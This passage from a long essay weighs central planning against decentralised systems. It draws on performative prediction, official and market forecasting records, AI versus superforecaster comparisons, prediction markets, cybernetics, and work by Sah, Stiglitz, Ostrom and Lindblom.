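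One objection to Popper's argument is that people can predict a discovery's effects without knowing its content. An engineer may reasonably expect batteries to be cheaper in five years because prices have fallen in the past, without knowing which improvement will lower them, and many plans need only the price. The argument is therefore strongest against detailed long-range plans, and Popper accepted that economists could still predict what would happen under stated conditions. The argument applies equally to an entrepreneur who builds a factory that a new invention makes obsolete. Unlike the Lucas critique, it gives no reason to think that a central institution will forecast worse than anyone else.

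### Performative prediction

Machine-learning researchers took up the problem in 2020, when Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues published *Performative Prediction*. They studied models that change the data they are meant to predict, as when a hospital's forecast of heart disease leads to treatment that prevents it. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a cycle in which developers fit a model to data and then use it, which shifts the data.

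Researchers distinguish two standards for such a model. It is performatively stable if no rival would have better fitted the data that resulted from using the model, as is true of the road authority's forecast of 66.7. It is performatively optimal if no rival would have been more accurate had it been used instead.

Perdomo's 2025 paper shows that stable forecasts can be almost useless. Suppose an event's true probability is always one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is 50% or lower, and one point below it otherwise. No fixed forecast is right. But a forecaster who switches at random between 50% and a figure just above it will be right on average, since the event will happen about half the time. These forecasts are stable, but a forecaster who always said 0% would have a far better record, because that forecast would cut the event's probability to 1% and so be only slightly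 wrong.

Judging forecasters only by accuracy gives them a reason to make events more predictable, whether or not this is good for anyone. The pursuit of profit creates a similar danger. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) notes that firms with a lot of "performative power", the ability to steer people with their predictions, can steer them towards whatever is most profitable.

Perdomo also proved that a forecaster can learn well-calibrated random forecasts from experience, even if people's reactions jump at a threshold and the forecaster does not know the reaction in advance. The error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of observations, so a hundred times as many observations cut it to about a tenth. This largely answers the objection that the forecaster must know R, but the proof assumes that the reaction stays the same. A hospital with thousands of similar patients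 may come close to meeting that assumption. A central bank makes only a few major policy changes in a decade, and people may respond to each one differently because they remember the last.

*Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) rejects the search for a stable point. It treats the influence of predictions on people as a permanent part of applied machine learning that institutions have to keep managing.

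### Central banks and AI traders

Brunnermeier, an economist at Princeton, presented his paper to central bankers at Jackson Hole, Wyoming, in August 2026. Central banks and traders already try to work out what the other is thinking. A bank announces how it will set short-term interest rates, and traders adjust long-term rates in anticipation. The bank then studies those long-term rates to learn what traders know, but the rates partly reflect the traders' opinion of the bank itself.

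He fears that AI agents will make this contest one-sided. They can learn from a central bank's speeches, minutes and past decisions, but nobody can translate the agents' decision rules into terms people understand. He calls this asymmetric understanding, and thinks it makes the Lucas critique "bite twice". AI agents would adapt to a new policy faster than people do, and economists could not identify the agents' underlying aims, so they could not use the usual remedy of modelling them.

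Traders could then trap the bank by borrowing so heavily that a rise in interest rates would cause a crisis, which may force it to keep rates low. This is easier when the bank is predictable, because borrowing looks safer. Brunnermeier suggests simple, strict rules and less openness. He doubts that a bank could keep a rule secret, since AI agents would infer it from the bank's behaviour, so he thinks the only reliable form of ambiguity is real randomness within announced limits. Like Holmes's coin, this would make the bank harder to predict, but it would also hurt businesses and households that rely on knowing where interest rates are heading.

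Brunnermeier describes an extreme scenario, but he expects AI's benefits to finance to outweigh its risks. Raghuram Rajan, a former governor of India's central bank, questioned the scenario in his reply at the meeting, *Discussion of Brunnermeier's "Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance"*. He asked whether the contest would really be between humans and AI, or between humans with AI and other humans with AI. He also argued that differences between AI systems make it harder for them to coordinate. Brunnermeier thinks traders would keep their advantage even if central banks used AI, but he doesn't measure how large it would be. Ann Saphir reported for Reuters that the central bankers at the meeting were more concerned about nearer-term problems.

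Even if Brunnermeier is right, his scenario only partly favours markets, because he expects human traders to find prices harder to interpret too. That would matter little to Hayek's tin users, but it would hurt investors who, like Plott and Sunder's traders, try to learn from prices what other people know.

### Whether size makes the problem worse

Traders and firms face reflexivity too, but usually on a smaller scale. Suppose a local newsletter's forecast reaches only 1% of the drivers who would have heard the road authority's. The outcome is then 100 − 0.005 × forecast. If the newsletter forecasts 100, ignoring its own influence, the outcome is 99.5, compared with 50 when the authority made the same mistake. Similarly, most shopkeepers can estimate next month's sandal sales without changing how many sandals the country buys.

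This protection disappears if many small forecasters say the same thing. A hundred newsletters that each reach a different 1% of drivers have the same combined effect as the authority, although each may think its own influence is negligible. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* describes a similar effect in finance, citing research by the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Yuval Millo. They found that the Black–Scholes–Merton model, a formula for pricing options (contracts giving the right to buy or sell something later at a set price), "made itself true" by shaping how traders behaved. No central institution had to impose it. Bubbles and cascades can also begin when many people act alike. Rajan thinks this may be the greatest danger from AI traders, and compares it to portfolio insurance in 1987, when many investors followed similar rules for selling as prices fell.

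Central institutions are large and visible, so people's reactions to their forecasts and policies matter more, which adds to the difficulty when people work against them. A trader can keep a forecast secret until after buying, but a central bank that promises to defend an exchange rate tells speculators what it will do, and they can bet that it will run out of reserves. Visibility helps when people's belief makes a forecast come true, as when a trusted central bank calms depositors.

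Reflexivity also weakens one of the best replies to premise (4), that a central institution can test a policy in one province before imposing it everywhere. If the planning office rations boots in a single province, people there can shop across the border and may wait for the trial to end before changing their habits. They could do neither under a permanent national scheme, so even a careful trial may not reveal how they would respond to one.

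## The record of official forecasts, markets and crowds

If a central institution can't fully test a policy in advance, it has to rely on forecasts, and premise (4) is most worrying if those forecasts are poor. Economists have kept records of official and private forecasts of growth and inflation for decades, so we can check whether people outside the centre did any better.

### Recessions

*How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (An, Jalles and Loungani, 2018) compared growth forecasts with outcomes in 63 countries between 1992 and 2014. The official forecasts came from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), and the private ones were averages compiled by the firm Consensus Economics. Output fell in 153 of the 1,306 yearly observations, or about 12%. The table shows how many of those 153 recessions the forecasters missed, meaning they still expected growth.

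| Date of forecast | Missed by private forecasters | Missed by the IMF |
|---|---|---|
| April of the year before | 148 | 147 |
| October of the year before | 139 | 136 |
| April of the recession year | 69 | 72 |
| October of the recession year | 35 | 40 |

In April of the year before, private forecasters predicted five recessions and the IMF predicted six. On average, both expected growth of about 3%, which was almost six percentage points too high. The private forecasters also predicted eight recessions that did not happen. Someone who predicted growth for every country in every year would have been right 1,153 times, compared with 1,150 for the private forecasters.

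Counting missed recessions makes forecasters look somewhat worse than they are. Suppose an economist sees a 30% chance that output will fall by 3% and a 70% chance that it will grow by 3%. Her expected growth rate is 1.2%. If she publishes that figure and a recession follows, it counts as a miss, even though she knew the risk was serious.

But An and colleagues also found that forecasters cut their figures in small steps. If they had made full use of each piece of news, one cut would not have helped predict the next. Forecasters also failed to foresee booms, which suggests that they lacked information or good models and were not merely reluctant to announce bad news.

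### The inflation of 2021 and 2022

Inflation forecasts are easy to misjudge because statisticians publish several price indices. The Bank of England forecasts the consumer prices index (CPI), and CPI inflation peaked at 11.1% in late 2022. CPIH, which also includes owner-occupiers' housing costs, rose by a little over 9%. An Economics Observatory explainer describes the Bank's failure using the CPIH figure and gives the CPI figure only later. Comparing a CPI forecast with the CPIH outcome makes the miss look more than a point smaller than it was. The Bank's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026) uses CPI for both and puts the peak more than eight points above the forecasts of mid-2021.

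In 2023 the Bank asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting. His review, *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (Bernanke, 2024), compared the inflation forecasts of several central banks, each for the price index that the bank targets. He scored them by root mean squared error, which gives extra weight to large misses. For example, errors of one point and seven points give a score of five, although their average size is four. The table gives the scores, in percentage points, for forecasts one year ahead.

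| Forecaster | 2015 to 2019 | Mid-2021 to late 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Bank of England | 0.64 | 4.60 |
| Private forecasters of UK inflation | 0.62 | 4.67 |
| European Central Bank | 0.67 | 4.99 |
| Sweden's Riksbank | 0.38 | 5.01 |
| Reserve Bank of New Zealand | 0.65 | 4.22 |
| Norges Bank (Norway) | 1.02 | 3.63 |
| Bank of Canada | 0.41 | 3.07 |

The differences between countries are weak evidence of skill, because shocks such as the rise in gas prices hurt Britain and the euro area more than others. The fairest comparison is between the Bank and private forecasters of British inflation. They did equally badly, and the correlation between their errors was 0.97.

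That correlation is also why combining their forecasts would hardly have helped. If two forecasters are equally accurate and their errors have a correlation of r, the typical error of their average is √((1 + r)/2) times that of either one. Averaging therefore removes 29% of the error when the errors are uncorrelated, but less than 1% when the correlation is 0.97.

The Bank estimates that later rises in energy prices account for about half of its peak error, and other global factors for most of the rest. Forecasters in the summer of 2021 could hardly have allowed for Russia's invasion of Ukraine. This defence doesn't cover the period after 2022, when the Bank's medium-term forecasts of inflation and wages repeatedly proved too low. Its staff think that firms and workers may have changed how they set prices and wages.

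These scores support the part of premise (4) about poor forecasts, but they don't show that outsiders forecast better. They also don't show what dispersed knowledge could achieve, because the private forecasters were professionals working largely from the same official statistics, rather than from the local observations of thousands of people such as shopkeepers.

### What the Bank of England has changed

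Some of the Bank's errors were not caused by missing information. In February 2021 it assumed, by convention, that the government's furlough scheme, which paid the wages of idle workers, would end on the announced date, even though most people expected an extension. The government soon extended the scheme, and unemployment came in below the forecast. Bernanke also found that the Bank's software was out of date, that its main economic model had significant shortcomings, and that its habit of slightly adjusting the previous forecast could hide changes in the economy.

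He recommended paying less attention to the central forecast and publishing alternative scenarios beside it. The Bank has since begun publishing evaluations of its errors. Its forecast used to represent the "best collective judgement" of the committee that sets interest rates, but now only has to be a baseline that most members find reasonable. In April 2026, when war in the Middle East made energy prices very uncertain, the Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) contained three scenarios and no central forecast.

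By November 2026 the Bank had returned to a central projection, with two scenarios. According to that month's *Monetary Policy Report*, inflation in September was 3.5%, 0.4 percentage points above the July projection, mainly because motor fuel prices had risen when the Bank had projected a fall.

Considering different futures can help a central institution rely less on one speculative prediction, because its members can look for a decision that would be tolerable in several scenarios. The members still have to choose one interest rate for the whole country, and in November they raised it to 4%.

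The Bank's own evaluation found that between 2015 and 2025 it was about as accurate as the average outside forecaster on inflation and growth, and slightly more accurate on unemployment. But a simple statistical model using only past unemployment would have had a typical error about a fifth smaller when forecasting unemployment a year ahead, partly because the Bank's forecasts had followed the changing end dates of the furlough scheme.

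### Experts and forecasting tournaments

The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested forecasters on a much wider range of questions. From the mid-1980s he spent almost twenty years collecting predictions from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. He typically asked them how likely something was to rise, fall or stay about the same. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) he reported that simple rules, such as assuming that recent trends would continue, beat the experts. Specialists did little better in their own field than well-informed outsiders. People who drew on many ideas were more accurate than those who explained everything with one big theory.

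Tetlock's results encouraged a search for better methods. From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, ran a tournament in which university teams forecast hundreds of world events. The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won with thousands of volunteers. The project called the most accurate 2% of its volunteers superforecasters and put them into special teams.

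Part of its success came from how it combined the volunteers' answers. Suppose three people all start by thinking an event is 50% likely, and each then finds a different clue that alone would raise the probability to 70%. Their average forecast is 70%, but each clue multiplies the odds by 7/3, so someone who had all three would put the odds at 343 to 27, or about 93%. A plain average is therefore too cautious when people know different things, though 70% would be right if all three had got their clue from the same newspaper article.

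The project also randomly assigned people either to bet on events in a prediction market or to state probabilities directly. Pavel Atanasov and colleagues reported in 2017 that, across more than 2,400 participants and 261 events, market prices were more accurate than a plain average of the stated probabilities. However, the probabilities stated by people working in teams beat the market once statisticians gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and moved the combined probability closer to 0 or 100 per cent.

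This is good evidence for using many people's knowledge, but the winning method was not decentralised in the sense used here. The organisers chose the questions, weights and formula and produced one answer, which a central institution could also do.

The tournament is also weaker evidence against committees than people often suppose. The popular claim that superforecasters were 30% more accurate than intelligence analysts with access to secrets rests on a comparison with prices in a market where analysts traded, not with a committee's conclusions. Much of the gap may have come from how the forecasts were combined. Volunteers who discussed questions in teams did better than those who worked alone, so discussion itself was not the problem.

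### People, crowds and AI in 2026

AI systems have now caught up with most human forecasters. ForecastBench, a continuing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, includes questions about how published data series will change and questions from prediction markets and forecasting websites. In July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the accuracy of several AI systems was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, was also the first to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

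The superforecasters last made predictions for ForecastBench in 2024, so the institute has to estimate how they would have done on newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving machines with a fixed human record. The objection is fair, though Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions. In April 2026, its *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* could still report a clear human lead on market questions, with superforecasters scoring 80.3 and the nearest AI 75.8.

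Other contests between human and AI forecasters are just as close. Humans took the first two places in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, a tournament of about fifty questions, and an AI came third. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes the best humans and the best AIs as too close to separate, with AIs perhaps slightly ahead in finance and humans slightly ahead elsewhere. On the Metaculus website, ordinary users' combined forecast was still a little more accurate in May 2026 than AI models without special forecasting software, and professional forecasters were well ahead of both.

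Market prices are hard to beat. ForecastBench gives entrants the current market price for its market questions, so they could copy it. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, calculated that 442 of the forecasters with enough results to test had scored worse than the price. None had clearly beaten it after he allowed for the number of forecasters tested. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest.

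### How a price becomes a probability

A prediction market sells contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. On Kalshi, an American exchange that opened in 2021, that sum is $1. *Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets* (Diercks, Katz and Wright, 2026) gives an example from July 2025, when traders were betting on the top of the Federal Reserve's target range for its interest rate after the December meeting. A contract that paid if the top was above 4% last traded at 40 cents, and one that paid if it was above 4.25% last traded at 22 cents.

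The range moves in quarter-point steps, so only a top of exactly 4.25% would make the first contract pay out but not the second. The prices imply a probability of 40 − 22 = 18% for that outcome. A trader who thought it was 25% could buy the first contract and sell the second, at a net cost of 18 cents for an expected payout of 25 cents. If enough traders did this, the gap between the two prices would widen towards 25 cents.

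Diercks and colleagues compared forecasts from Kalshi's prediction markets with the Bloomberg consensus, a survey of professional forecasters, on American data released since 2022. On the day of release, Kalshi's median forecast for CPI inflation was off by an average of 0.063 percentage points, compared with 0.081 for the survey. This gap is statistically significant only at the loose 10% level. The two did not differ significantly on unemployment or on inflation excluding food and energy.

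Kalshi's median forecast on the day before each meeting also correctly predicted every decision on interest rates. Forecasts from financial futures were wrong about one meeting, in September 2024, when traders had to predict whether a cut would be small or large. About 150 days ahead, Kalshi was roughly as accurate as the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's survey of market professionals.

None of these comparisons used the Federal Reserve's own forecasts. They also provide little evidence about whether markets can foresee surprises like the one in 2021. Predicting an inflation figure on the morning of its release is far easier than predicting it a year earlier, and Kalshi's contracts on annual inflation began only in November 2022, after American inflation had peaked. The market's clearer advantage is that it gives a probability for every outcome and updates it continuously, while the survey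 gives a single figure shortly before the release.

### What can go wrong with the price

Hayek's tin users save money by acting on what they know, because they use less tin. People who know something small about a national figure have much less reason to trade on it. Suppose a garage owner sees local petrol prices rising, which makes high inflation 0.1 percentage points more likely than the market price implies. If she spends $100 on 250 contracts at 40 cents each, she can expect to gain 25 cents in total before fees, with a good chance of losing the whole $100. She probably won't trade, so the market price won't reflect what she knows.

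Thin trading is a related problem. The busiest contracts on American interest rates have volumes in the millions, but some on extreme outcomes have changed hands only once or twice. The last price of these rarely traded contracts may be out of date, and extreme outcomes are often the ones a central bank most needs to know about. Prices for unlikely events also tend to be too high. Constantin Bürgi, Wanying Deng and Karl Whelan found that people who bought Kalshi contracts for less than 10 cents lost more than 60% of their money on average. If that loss applied to a 5-cent contract, the event's true probability would be about 2%.

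Some traders may deliberately pay more than a contract is worth, as people do for insurance. A business with large debts, for example, might overpay for a contract that pays out when interest rates are high. Diercks and colleagues found some signs that prices overstate the chances of high inflation and high unemployment for this reason, although the probabilities were fairly accurate overall.

A trader may also try to move the price to influence public opinion. Robin Hanson and Ryan Oprea argued in 2009 that such manipulation can make a market more accurate, because better-informed traders can profit by betting against a false price. This works only if the market has such traders and they have enough money. During the last two weeks of the 2012 American presidential campaign, a single trader on the website Intrade placed about a third of all the money bet on Mitt Romney and lost several million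 dollars. Outsiders don't know whether the trader wanted profit or publicity.

AI systems now search for such mispricing and can correct it, but their profits also show how much of it there was. One founder told Astral Codex Ten that his system had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. He didn't expect to repeat this, because his system had already taken most of the easy money and others were competing for the rest.

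Traders can also disagree about what happened. In 2025 they bet more than $200 million on Polymarket, a rival of Kalshi, on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit before July. He wore a black jacket and matching trousers to a NATO summit. Many news outlets called the outfit a suit, but the holders of a digital token, who settle such disputes by vote, ruled that he had not worn one. Even a prediction market therefore relies on a small central institution to make rulings that bind every trader. Inflation contracts are less open to dispute because an official statistics office supplies the answer.

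### A central bank that consults the market

Official and private forecasters have both missed most recessions and the inflation surge of 2021, so those failures give no reason to prefer either group. Carefully pooled forecasts have been more accurate than those of most individuals on questions whose answers are known within months. This raises the question of whether a central institution could answer the objection in premise (4) by using a market or a crowd to make its forecasts.

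The Bank of England already relies partly on markets, building its forecasts on the future path of interest rates and energy prices implied by financial markets. Taylor (2026), a member of the Bank's interest-rate committee, argues in the speech *Central reservations* that market prices have been a very poor guide to future interest rates in both Britain and America over the past twenty years. Recent prices have included a premium for risk, so the Bank's forecasts assumed higher interest rates than traders expected. To bring predicted inflation back to the 2% target despite those high rates, the forecasts had to include extra spending that never appeared. From February 2025 to February 2026, the errors were persistently in one direction.

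Taylor wants to keep a central forecast but rely more on judgement and several simple models. Aikman and Barwell (2026), who collected reactions to Bernanke's review, report a debate over whether the committee should publish its preferred path for interest rates. The committee cannot learn what it should do from traders who are trying to guess its decision.

A market would be more useful if it could predict the result of each possible decision, but the obvious way to design one can produce misleading predictions. Suppose the economy is equally likely to be hot or calm, and that raising interest rates always lowers inflation by one percentage point.

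| Economy | Inflation if the bank raises rates | Inflation if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Hot | 4% | 5% |
| Calm | 1% | 2% |

Suppose the bank will raise rates only when the economy is hot. Traders should then expect inflation of 4% if it raises them and 2% if it doesn't. A committee that treated the difference as the effect of its decision would conclude that higher rates raise inflation by two points, when they actually lower it by one. The bank could avoid this error by sometimes deciding at random, but few central banks would set interest rates that way.

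Consulting a market can therefore improve some of a central institution's forecasts and reveal how uncertain people are. It doesn't address the other half of premise (4), because any remaining error still affects everyone through a single decision. It also works only for questions that somebody has thought to ask and that enough people want to bet on. The planning office would need separate contracts for each size and type of boot in each town, and most would attract hardly any traders. A shopkeeper who hears that the local school has changed its uniform would gain far more from ordering the right boots than from betting on how many the town will need.

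## How decentralised systems can cope without forecasting

The shopkeeper who orders boots to match a new school uniform does not need a national forecast. Premise (5) is that decentralised systems in general need fewer predictions about the whole system, and that their other mistakes do less damage and are discovered sooner. Several mechanisms could make this true, but each works only under certain conditions, and a system may meet the conditions for one but not for another.

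### Correcting errors quickly

W. Ross Ashby, a founder of cybernetics (the study of control in machines and living things), explained in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) that a system can deal with unforeseen disturbances by responding to their effects. The thermostat in a water bath cannot detect that someone is about to put in a cold flask, so it turns on the heat only once the temperature has begun to fall. Similarly, a shopkeeper may discover that a boot is popular only when the shelf starts to empty.

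Ashby showed that correcting errors after they occur can never work perfectly. A thermostat, for example, gets its information about disturbances from the errors they cause, so if it kept the temperature exactly constant, it would get no information. But small errors can help to prevent large ones if the harm builds up gradually. A shop usually runs out of one size of boot before it runs out of all of them, so it has time to reorder. When the first error could be disastrous, as in the design of a dam, somebody has to get the prediction right.

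The speed of the response also matters. Suppose customers at one shop start wanting 10 more pairs a week. If the shopkeeper adjusts the orders after a week, the shop loses 10 sales, compared with about 93 if it has to wait 65 days for a planning office to respond.

Local decision-makers can also react too late, or too often. Suppose a shop is 20 pairs of shoes short and deliveries take three weeks. A shopkeeper who orders another 20 pairs every week until the first delivery arrives will end up with 60. Farmers can make the same mistake. If they all breed more pigs when the price is high, the pigs reach the market at the same time and the price collapses. People can therefore correct mistakes quickly only if they see the results of one decision before they make the next.

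### Having enough different responses

Ashby's best-known result, the law of requisite variety, limits what a controller can achieve with only a few responses. Suppose local demand for boots can take nine forms, and the planning office has three standard allocations. Suppose also that any given allocation produces a different result for each form of demand. Each allocation can then produce the desired result for at most one form, so the office can satisfy at most three of the nine. Ashby proved that in such cases the number of different outcomes cannot be smaller than the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses, which here is 9/3 = 3. If variety is measured in logarithms, the law becomes

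variety of outcomes ≥ variety of disturbances − variety of responses.

Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* subtracts a further term for buffering, which absorbs disturbances without any response. A shop with a month's spare stock, for example, can ignore a busy Saturday. The page also describes a bacterium that copes with a complicated environment using only two actions, increasing or decreasing its random movement. The popular version of the law, that a controller must be as varied as its surroundings, is therefore too strong.

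The law concerns how many responses are available, regardless of who chooses them, so it does not in itself favour decentralised systems. Ten shops that each choose between three orders can respond in 3¹⁰ = 59,049 ways. A central office has only three possible responses if it sends every shop the same order, but it has all 59,049 if it can send each shop a separate one. Its difficulty would then be knowing which to choose, which is premise (1) again.

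Ashby acknowledged that the law of requisite variety does not depend on experiment, since it is a theorem about how outcomes can be arranged in a table. Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, calls it a "limited tautology" that applies only in certain situations. The law implies that a controller with too few responses will fail, but it doesn't guarantee that one with more will succeed.

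*A Formal Definition of Scale-dependent Complexity* (Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam, 2022) extends the law to problems of different sizes. In one of its examples, two rooms need heat at unrelated times, so their thermostats must be able to act separately. If a single switch controlled both, and each room needed heat half the time, the switch would be wrong for one of the rooms half the time. In the same way, a single national education policy cannot suit towns with different needs. But Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam think it would be just as ineffective for each city to set its own policy on international trade. They add that parts that act together on a large scale must give up some of their freedom to act differently on a small one.

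A problem that affects everyone doesn't always require a joint decision. If two rooms get cold at once, their separate thermostats will both turn on the heat. Thousands of shops will likewise order more boots in a cold winter without consulting each other. A joint decision is necessary when separate responses would be too small or would undo one another, as when one city taxes an import that its neighbour doesn't tax.

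### Trying many things at once

When nobody can predict which idea will work, it may be enough for many people to try different ones. Suppose 20 firms each try a new design of boot, and each design has a 10% chance of success. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%.

Suppose the other 19 firms copy the first one's design. They all succeed or fail together, so the chance of any success falls to 10%. If the firms instead form four groups of five, and each group shares one design, the chance is about 34%. The expected number of successful firms is two in every case. Independence only raises the chance that at least one firm finds a working design, which is what matters if others can adopt it later.

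Copying is therefore harmful before the results are known and useful afterwards. *Collective minds* describes an experiment in which Maxime Derex and Robert Boyd tested something similar. Groups of six tried to discover chemical compounds in a virtual task, where the more advanced compounds built on earlier ones. Groups that split into three pairs and exchanged members twice got further than groups that worked together throughout.

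How much contact group members should have depends on the problem. As Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney (2026) explain in *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups*, closely connected groups do well on easy problems because good solutions spread quickly. On hard problems with many tempting but mediocre solutions, groups with fewer connections do better because their members keep exploring. Groups that start out separate and gradually form more connections can beat both. With too little contact, however, people cannot combine what they have found. The BaYaka, hunter-gatherers in Central Africa, use 32 medicinal plants, and according to *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture*, no individual in one study knew them all. The article suggests that living in separate camps with occasional contact may have helped them build up such knowledge, though this is hard to test because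 the process can take many generations.

Decentralised systems do not stay diverse automatically. In *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026), groups searched a grid over several rounds. The average distance between people's guesses fell from 43 cells to 10, and computer agents' guesses ended two or three cells apart. Who was connected to whom mattered mainly in the early rounds, before everyone was searching in much the same place. *Innovation and cumulative culture through tweaks and leaps in online programming contests* reports that entrants mostly copied the best entry so far, and that the field converged as a result. Each entrant had a good reason to copy, as a shoe manufacturer does when a rival's shoe sells well.

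Trials also cost money. In the example of the 20 firms, 18 fail on average, and someone has to bear their losses. The method works only if people can recognise success and if failing trials end, which in a market usually happens when a firm runs out of money.

### Keeping mistakes small

A decentralised system can also limit the damage from mistakes that nobody corrects in time. Suppose one country has a planning office that chooses a single boot for everyone, with a 10% chance of choosing a bad one. In another country, fifty manufacturers of equal size each choose a boot independently, with the same chance of error. On average, 10% of boots are bad in both countries. But the first country has a 10% chance that every boot is bad, while the second has less than a 1% chance that more than a fifth are bad. The manufacturers are no better at forecasting than the office, but each manufacturer's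 mistake affects only 2% of the country's boots.

In *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems*, Sah (1991) applies this reasoning to political power. He compares rulers to investment managers who each look after an equal share of a country's wealth. Having fewer managers doesn't change the average return, but it makes results more variable. A highly centralised country may get a leader like Singapore's Lee Kuan Yew or one like Uganda's Idi Amin. The variation can also lower average performance over time if one very bad period does lasting damage, for example by ruining a country's credit.

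Sah assumes in his comparison that larger units have no advantage in making decisions. He recognises that centralised countries may gain from coordination, but argues that coordination also causes delays and depends on imperfect communication.

Containment works only if failures stay where they start. *Decentralisation* (Bodó, Brekke and Hoepman, 2021) explains that in computer networks, the failure of a central server disconnects everyone, while a network with connections spread evenly among its members can survive the loss of a few. But some failures arise from how members interact, and fixing these requires some outside authority. For instance, banks that lend to one another can spread losses that would otherwise have stayed with one bank. Containment also fails when the harm falls on outsiders, as when tanneries pollute a river.

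### One approval or two

Separate decision-makers also make different kinds of mistakes from those in a chain of command. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) compares two ways of arranging a pair of evaluators who judge whether projects are worth carrying out. In a "polyarchy", such as a market with two firms, a project goes ahead if either evaluator approves it. In a "hierarchy", such as a ministry with two levels, both must approve. If each evaluator independently approves a given project with probability p, it goes ahead with probability p(2 − p) in the polyarchy and p² in the hierarchy.

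Suppose each evaluator approves 80% of good projects and 30% of bad ones. The polyarchy then accepts 96% of the good projects and 51% of the bad ones, while the hierarchy accepts 64% and 9%. The table shows the average results for 50 good and 50 bad projects if each bad project loses £1 million.

| Arrangement | Good projects accepted | Bad projects accepted | Profit if a good project earns £1 million | Profit if a good project earns £2 million |
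|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polyarchy | 48 | 25.5 | £22.5 million | £70.5 million |
| Hierarchy | 32 | 4.5 | £27.5 million | £59.5 million |

The hierarchy does better when gains and losses are equal, because each evaluator accepts bad projects more often than it rejects good ones, but the polyarchy does better once a good project earns more than about 1.3 times what a bad one loses. This favours separate decisions about inventions, where a few successes may cover the losses from many failures, and joint approval where a bad project could do enormous harm.

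In Sah's example, almost all the major office-equipment companies failed to see a market for photocopying, but Xerox did not need their approval. Similarly, two economics journals rejected the paper that introduced the Black–Scholes formula before one of them accepted it. Like the Walkman, these are successes chosen in hindsight, and a fair test would also count the bad projects that got a second chance.

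The comparison changes again if evaluators can adjust their standards. Sah and Stiglitz find that independent firms should be stricter than the levels of a hierarchy, because nobody checks their approvals and another firm has already rejected some of the projects they see. In the case they work out in full, the polyarchy then earns more than the hierarchy when fewer than half the projects are good, and less when most are. With fixed standards, by contrast, a worse mix of projects counts against the polyarchy. Neither arrangement is better in general, and a planned economy could use either. For example, the parallel funding agencies that Cottrell and Cockshott proposed would form a polyarchy under public ownership.

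### Shared resources without prices

People in Hayek's examples coordinate largely through prices, but people can also coordinate without them. The American political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that share a resource such as a pasture or a fishery. Each user gains by taking more, but everyone loses if all of them do. Many scholars had assumed that only state control or private ownership could prevent such overuse. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Ostrom described communities that had prevented it with rules of their own.

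About a hundred people fished from small boats in the inshore fishery at Alanya, Turkey. By the early 1970s they were in conflict over the best spots. Members of the local cooperative experimented with rules for more than ten years. They eventually listed all the usable fishing spots, spaced so that nets at one would not block fish from reaching the next. Each September the fishers drew lots for their starting places. Every day until January each boat moved one spot east, and from then until May one spot west, so everyone had a fair chance at the migrating fish.

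Nobody had to forecast which spot would be best on a given day, because every boat got its turn. The rules were also easy to enforce, since anyone who took a good spot out of turn would soon meet the person entitled to it. Ostrom doubted that officials could have designed such a system without keeping staff there for a long time to learn about the fishery. But the rules only settled who fished where and did not limit the total catch, so they would not necessarily prevent overfishing.

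The state still had a part in this, since national law allowed cooperatives to make local arrangements and the fishers gave copies of their agreement to the mayor and the local police. This makes Alanya a small example of a polycentric system, a term Ostrom's husband Vincent and two colleagues applied in 1961 to American cities with many overlapping local governments. In such a system, a village can allocate fishing spots while a regional or national body manages fish stocks that many villages share.

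Ostrom found that lasting arrangements tended to have clear membership, rules that users could help change, monitoring, and penalties that began small. Higher authorities also accepted the users' right to organise. Elsewhere in Turkey, at Bodrum and in the Bay of Izmir, larger and more divided groups of fishers failed to reach a similar agreement. Rahwan argues that as groups grow, a central authority that can punish people can stop them from free riding on others' restraint. Local rules may therefore need more central support as the number of users grows.

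### What a central institution can copy

Central institutions can also use several of these mechanisms. The American political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959) that sensible officials compare a few options that differ only slightly from the existing policy, choose one, and adjust it when they see the results. They do not try to work out every consequence of every possible policy. Because the steps are small, officials don't need to predict the effects of a large change, and they can correct most mistakes fairly quickly.

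This strengthens the objection to premise (4) that a central institution can often test a policy before imposing it. The planning office could test 20 boot designs in 20 towns, as China's government has tested many economic policies in a few regions first. The office might even learn more from its trials than competing firms would from theirs, because it could choose the towns at random and publish the failures, which firms often keep secret.

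But small steps do not suit every problem. The political scientist Yehezkel Dror objected in 1964 that Lindblom's method works only if existing policies are broadly satisfactory and the problem changes slowly. Some changes, such as a country's switch to driving on the right, also cannot be made gradually. Drivers acting separately could not make that switch, so decentralised systems have no advantage there.

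Lindblom's method was also partly decentralised. It relied on many agencies and interest groups, each of which would object when a policy harmed something the others had overlooked.

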